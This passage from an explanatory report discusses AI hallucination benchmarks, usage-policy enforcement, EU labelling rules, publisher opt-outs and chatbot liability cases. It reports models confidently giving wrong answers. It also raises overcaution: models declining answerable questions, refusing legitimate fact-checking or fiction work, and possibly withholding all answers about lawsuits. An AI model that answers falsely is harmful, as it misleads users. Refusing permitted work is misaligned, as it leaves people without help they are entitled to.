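Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". It updated the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It also reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google had released the two Gemini models only to selected users at the time.

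The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. If a model answers two thirds of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives wrong answers to about 20 of every 100 questions.

The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Using this formula with the published scores and guessing rates, we can roughly estimate how each model handled 100 questions.

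| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Carbon gives about ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless the harm is more than about four times the good. Claude gives about seven more right answers than Carbon but 13 more wrong ones, so it is better than Carbon only if the harm is less than about half the good. That might be true when someone is brainstorming, but it is very unlikely when they are checking a medicine's dose.

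A model that declined every question would make no errors, but it would be useless. Its overall score of zero would still have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. On the earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Part of that gap could come from questions that Argon declined but would have got right, though the scores don't separate these from questions it didn't know.

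The rates also depend on the version of the test. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% after the update, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed (51% and 50%). The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 4% to 59%, but it might explain smaller ones.

The test gives only indirect evidence about grounded answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that recognise gaps in their knowledge should be better at deciding when to search. But the test doesn't measure whether a model will decline to answer when its search finds only unreliable pages. NewsGuard's yearly tests suggested that web search may make models less likely to decline.

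### Banning users who set out to deceive

Providers also have rules against deliberate deception. Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, prohibits influence operations on behalf of governments, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits election interference. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bans misleading uses but allows exceptions for educational, scientific, documentary and artistic work.

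Companies enforce their usage rules by training models to refuse some requests, scanning use for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. A single comment might look like an ordinary opinion, so a provider has to look at patterns of use to find such an operation.

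Monitoring requires companies to examine people's conversations, and it can block legitimate work. A fact-checker may need a convincing version of a false claim to rebut it, and a novelist may want a character to believe one. A model that generates arguments against a conspiracy theory even when told to promote it, as GPT-5.2 usually did in Costello and colleagues' experiment, is also less useful to these users.

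Use policies also apply only to a provider's own customers. Someone can write false pages by hand, or with an open-weight model on their own computer where no provider can see the conversation, and then wait for search systems to find the pages. Google can ban the author of such a page from using Gemini, but Gemini could still retrieve the page. To stop that, Google would have to change how it ranks pages or restrict the sources Gemini uses.

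### Marking AI text under EU law

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable. The transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, both to companies that provide AI systems and to those that use them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output in a form that software can read, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

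The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content covers text as well as images, audio and video, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Article 50 exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

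Separately, anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must visibly disclose that AI generated it. This doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site would probably have to label an AI article about the Clovarin warning if nobody had reviewed it. The exception makes sense if an editor checks the facts, but an editor who reads quickly for style might miss that the agency only warned that Clovarin "may" harm bees.

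The European Commission also had experts draft a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. The first draft, published in December 2025, recommended combining several marking techniques because none is reliable enough alone. Text is the hardest to mark reliably because it loses its marks easily.

These duties concern AI authorship, and labels disclosing it have had mixed effects on readers. None of the duties requires a provider to show which page a claim came from or whether that page supports it.

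### Letting publishers opt out

Publishers have had little control over whether AI Overviews use their pages. During the spring 2026 audit, they could keep a page out by removing it from Google's index or blocking its preview text, but this also affected how the page appeared in ordinary search. By contrast, they could block the crawler that supplies the Gemini chatbot.

Money is a large part of the dispute. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited, and those ads earn publishers nothing when people read only the summary. The researchers warn that if publishers earn less, they may produce less of the reporting that good answers depend on.

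In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google's search business a special legal status that lets the regulator impose rules on it. In January 2026, the CMA proposed that publishers be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI answers, including whether publishers could refuse that use without losing access to search.

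An effective opt-out would be fairer to publishers but could make AI answers worse. Gemini already lacks content from the BBC, Reuters and other well-known publishers that block its crawler. If many of them also left AI Overviews, it would have to rely more on the remaining sites, including those whose owners want AI systems to repeat their claims. Paying publishers for their content might persuade more of them to stay, though smaller ones may have little power to negotiate.

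### Who is liable for a false answer?

Courts have begun to decide when a company must pay for what its chatbot writes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, but linked to a page on the airline's site that stated the opposite. Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the correct policy there. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable, ruling that he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

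This approach to citations is sensible because people rarely open them. But the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a company's advice about its own prices, which is different from a search engine summarising other people's pages.

OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. A radio host had sued because a journalist got a ChatGPT answer describing the host as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its accuracy. The journalist hadn't believed or published the claim, and the court found no fault by OpenAI that would justify damages.

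The court gave weight to warnings, but Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no significant effect on readers' views. A disclaimer may therefore protect a company in court without protecting readers. The court might also have ruled differently if the journalist had believed ChatGPT and published the accusation.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. Wolf River says the Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that the cited pages didn't support this. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, a kind of harm that was missing in the Georgia case.

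US law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but lawyers dispute whether this protection covers a summary that a company's own model wrote. If it doesn't, providers will have a strong reason to check accusations before showing them. But they may find it cheaper to withhold all answers about lawsuits against named businesses. A homeowner who asks about a solar company that the attorney general really is suing would then get no warning from the summary.
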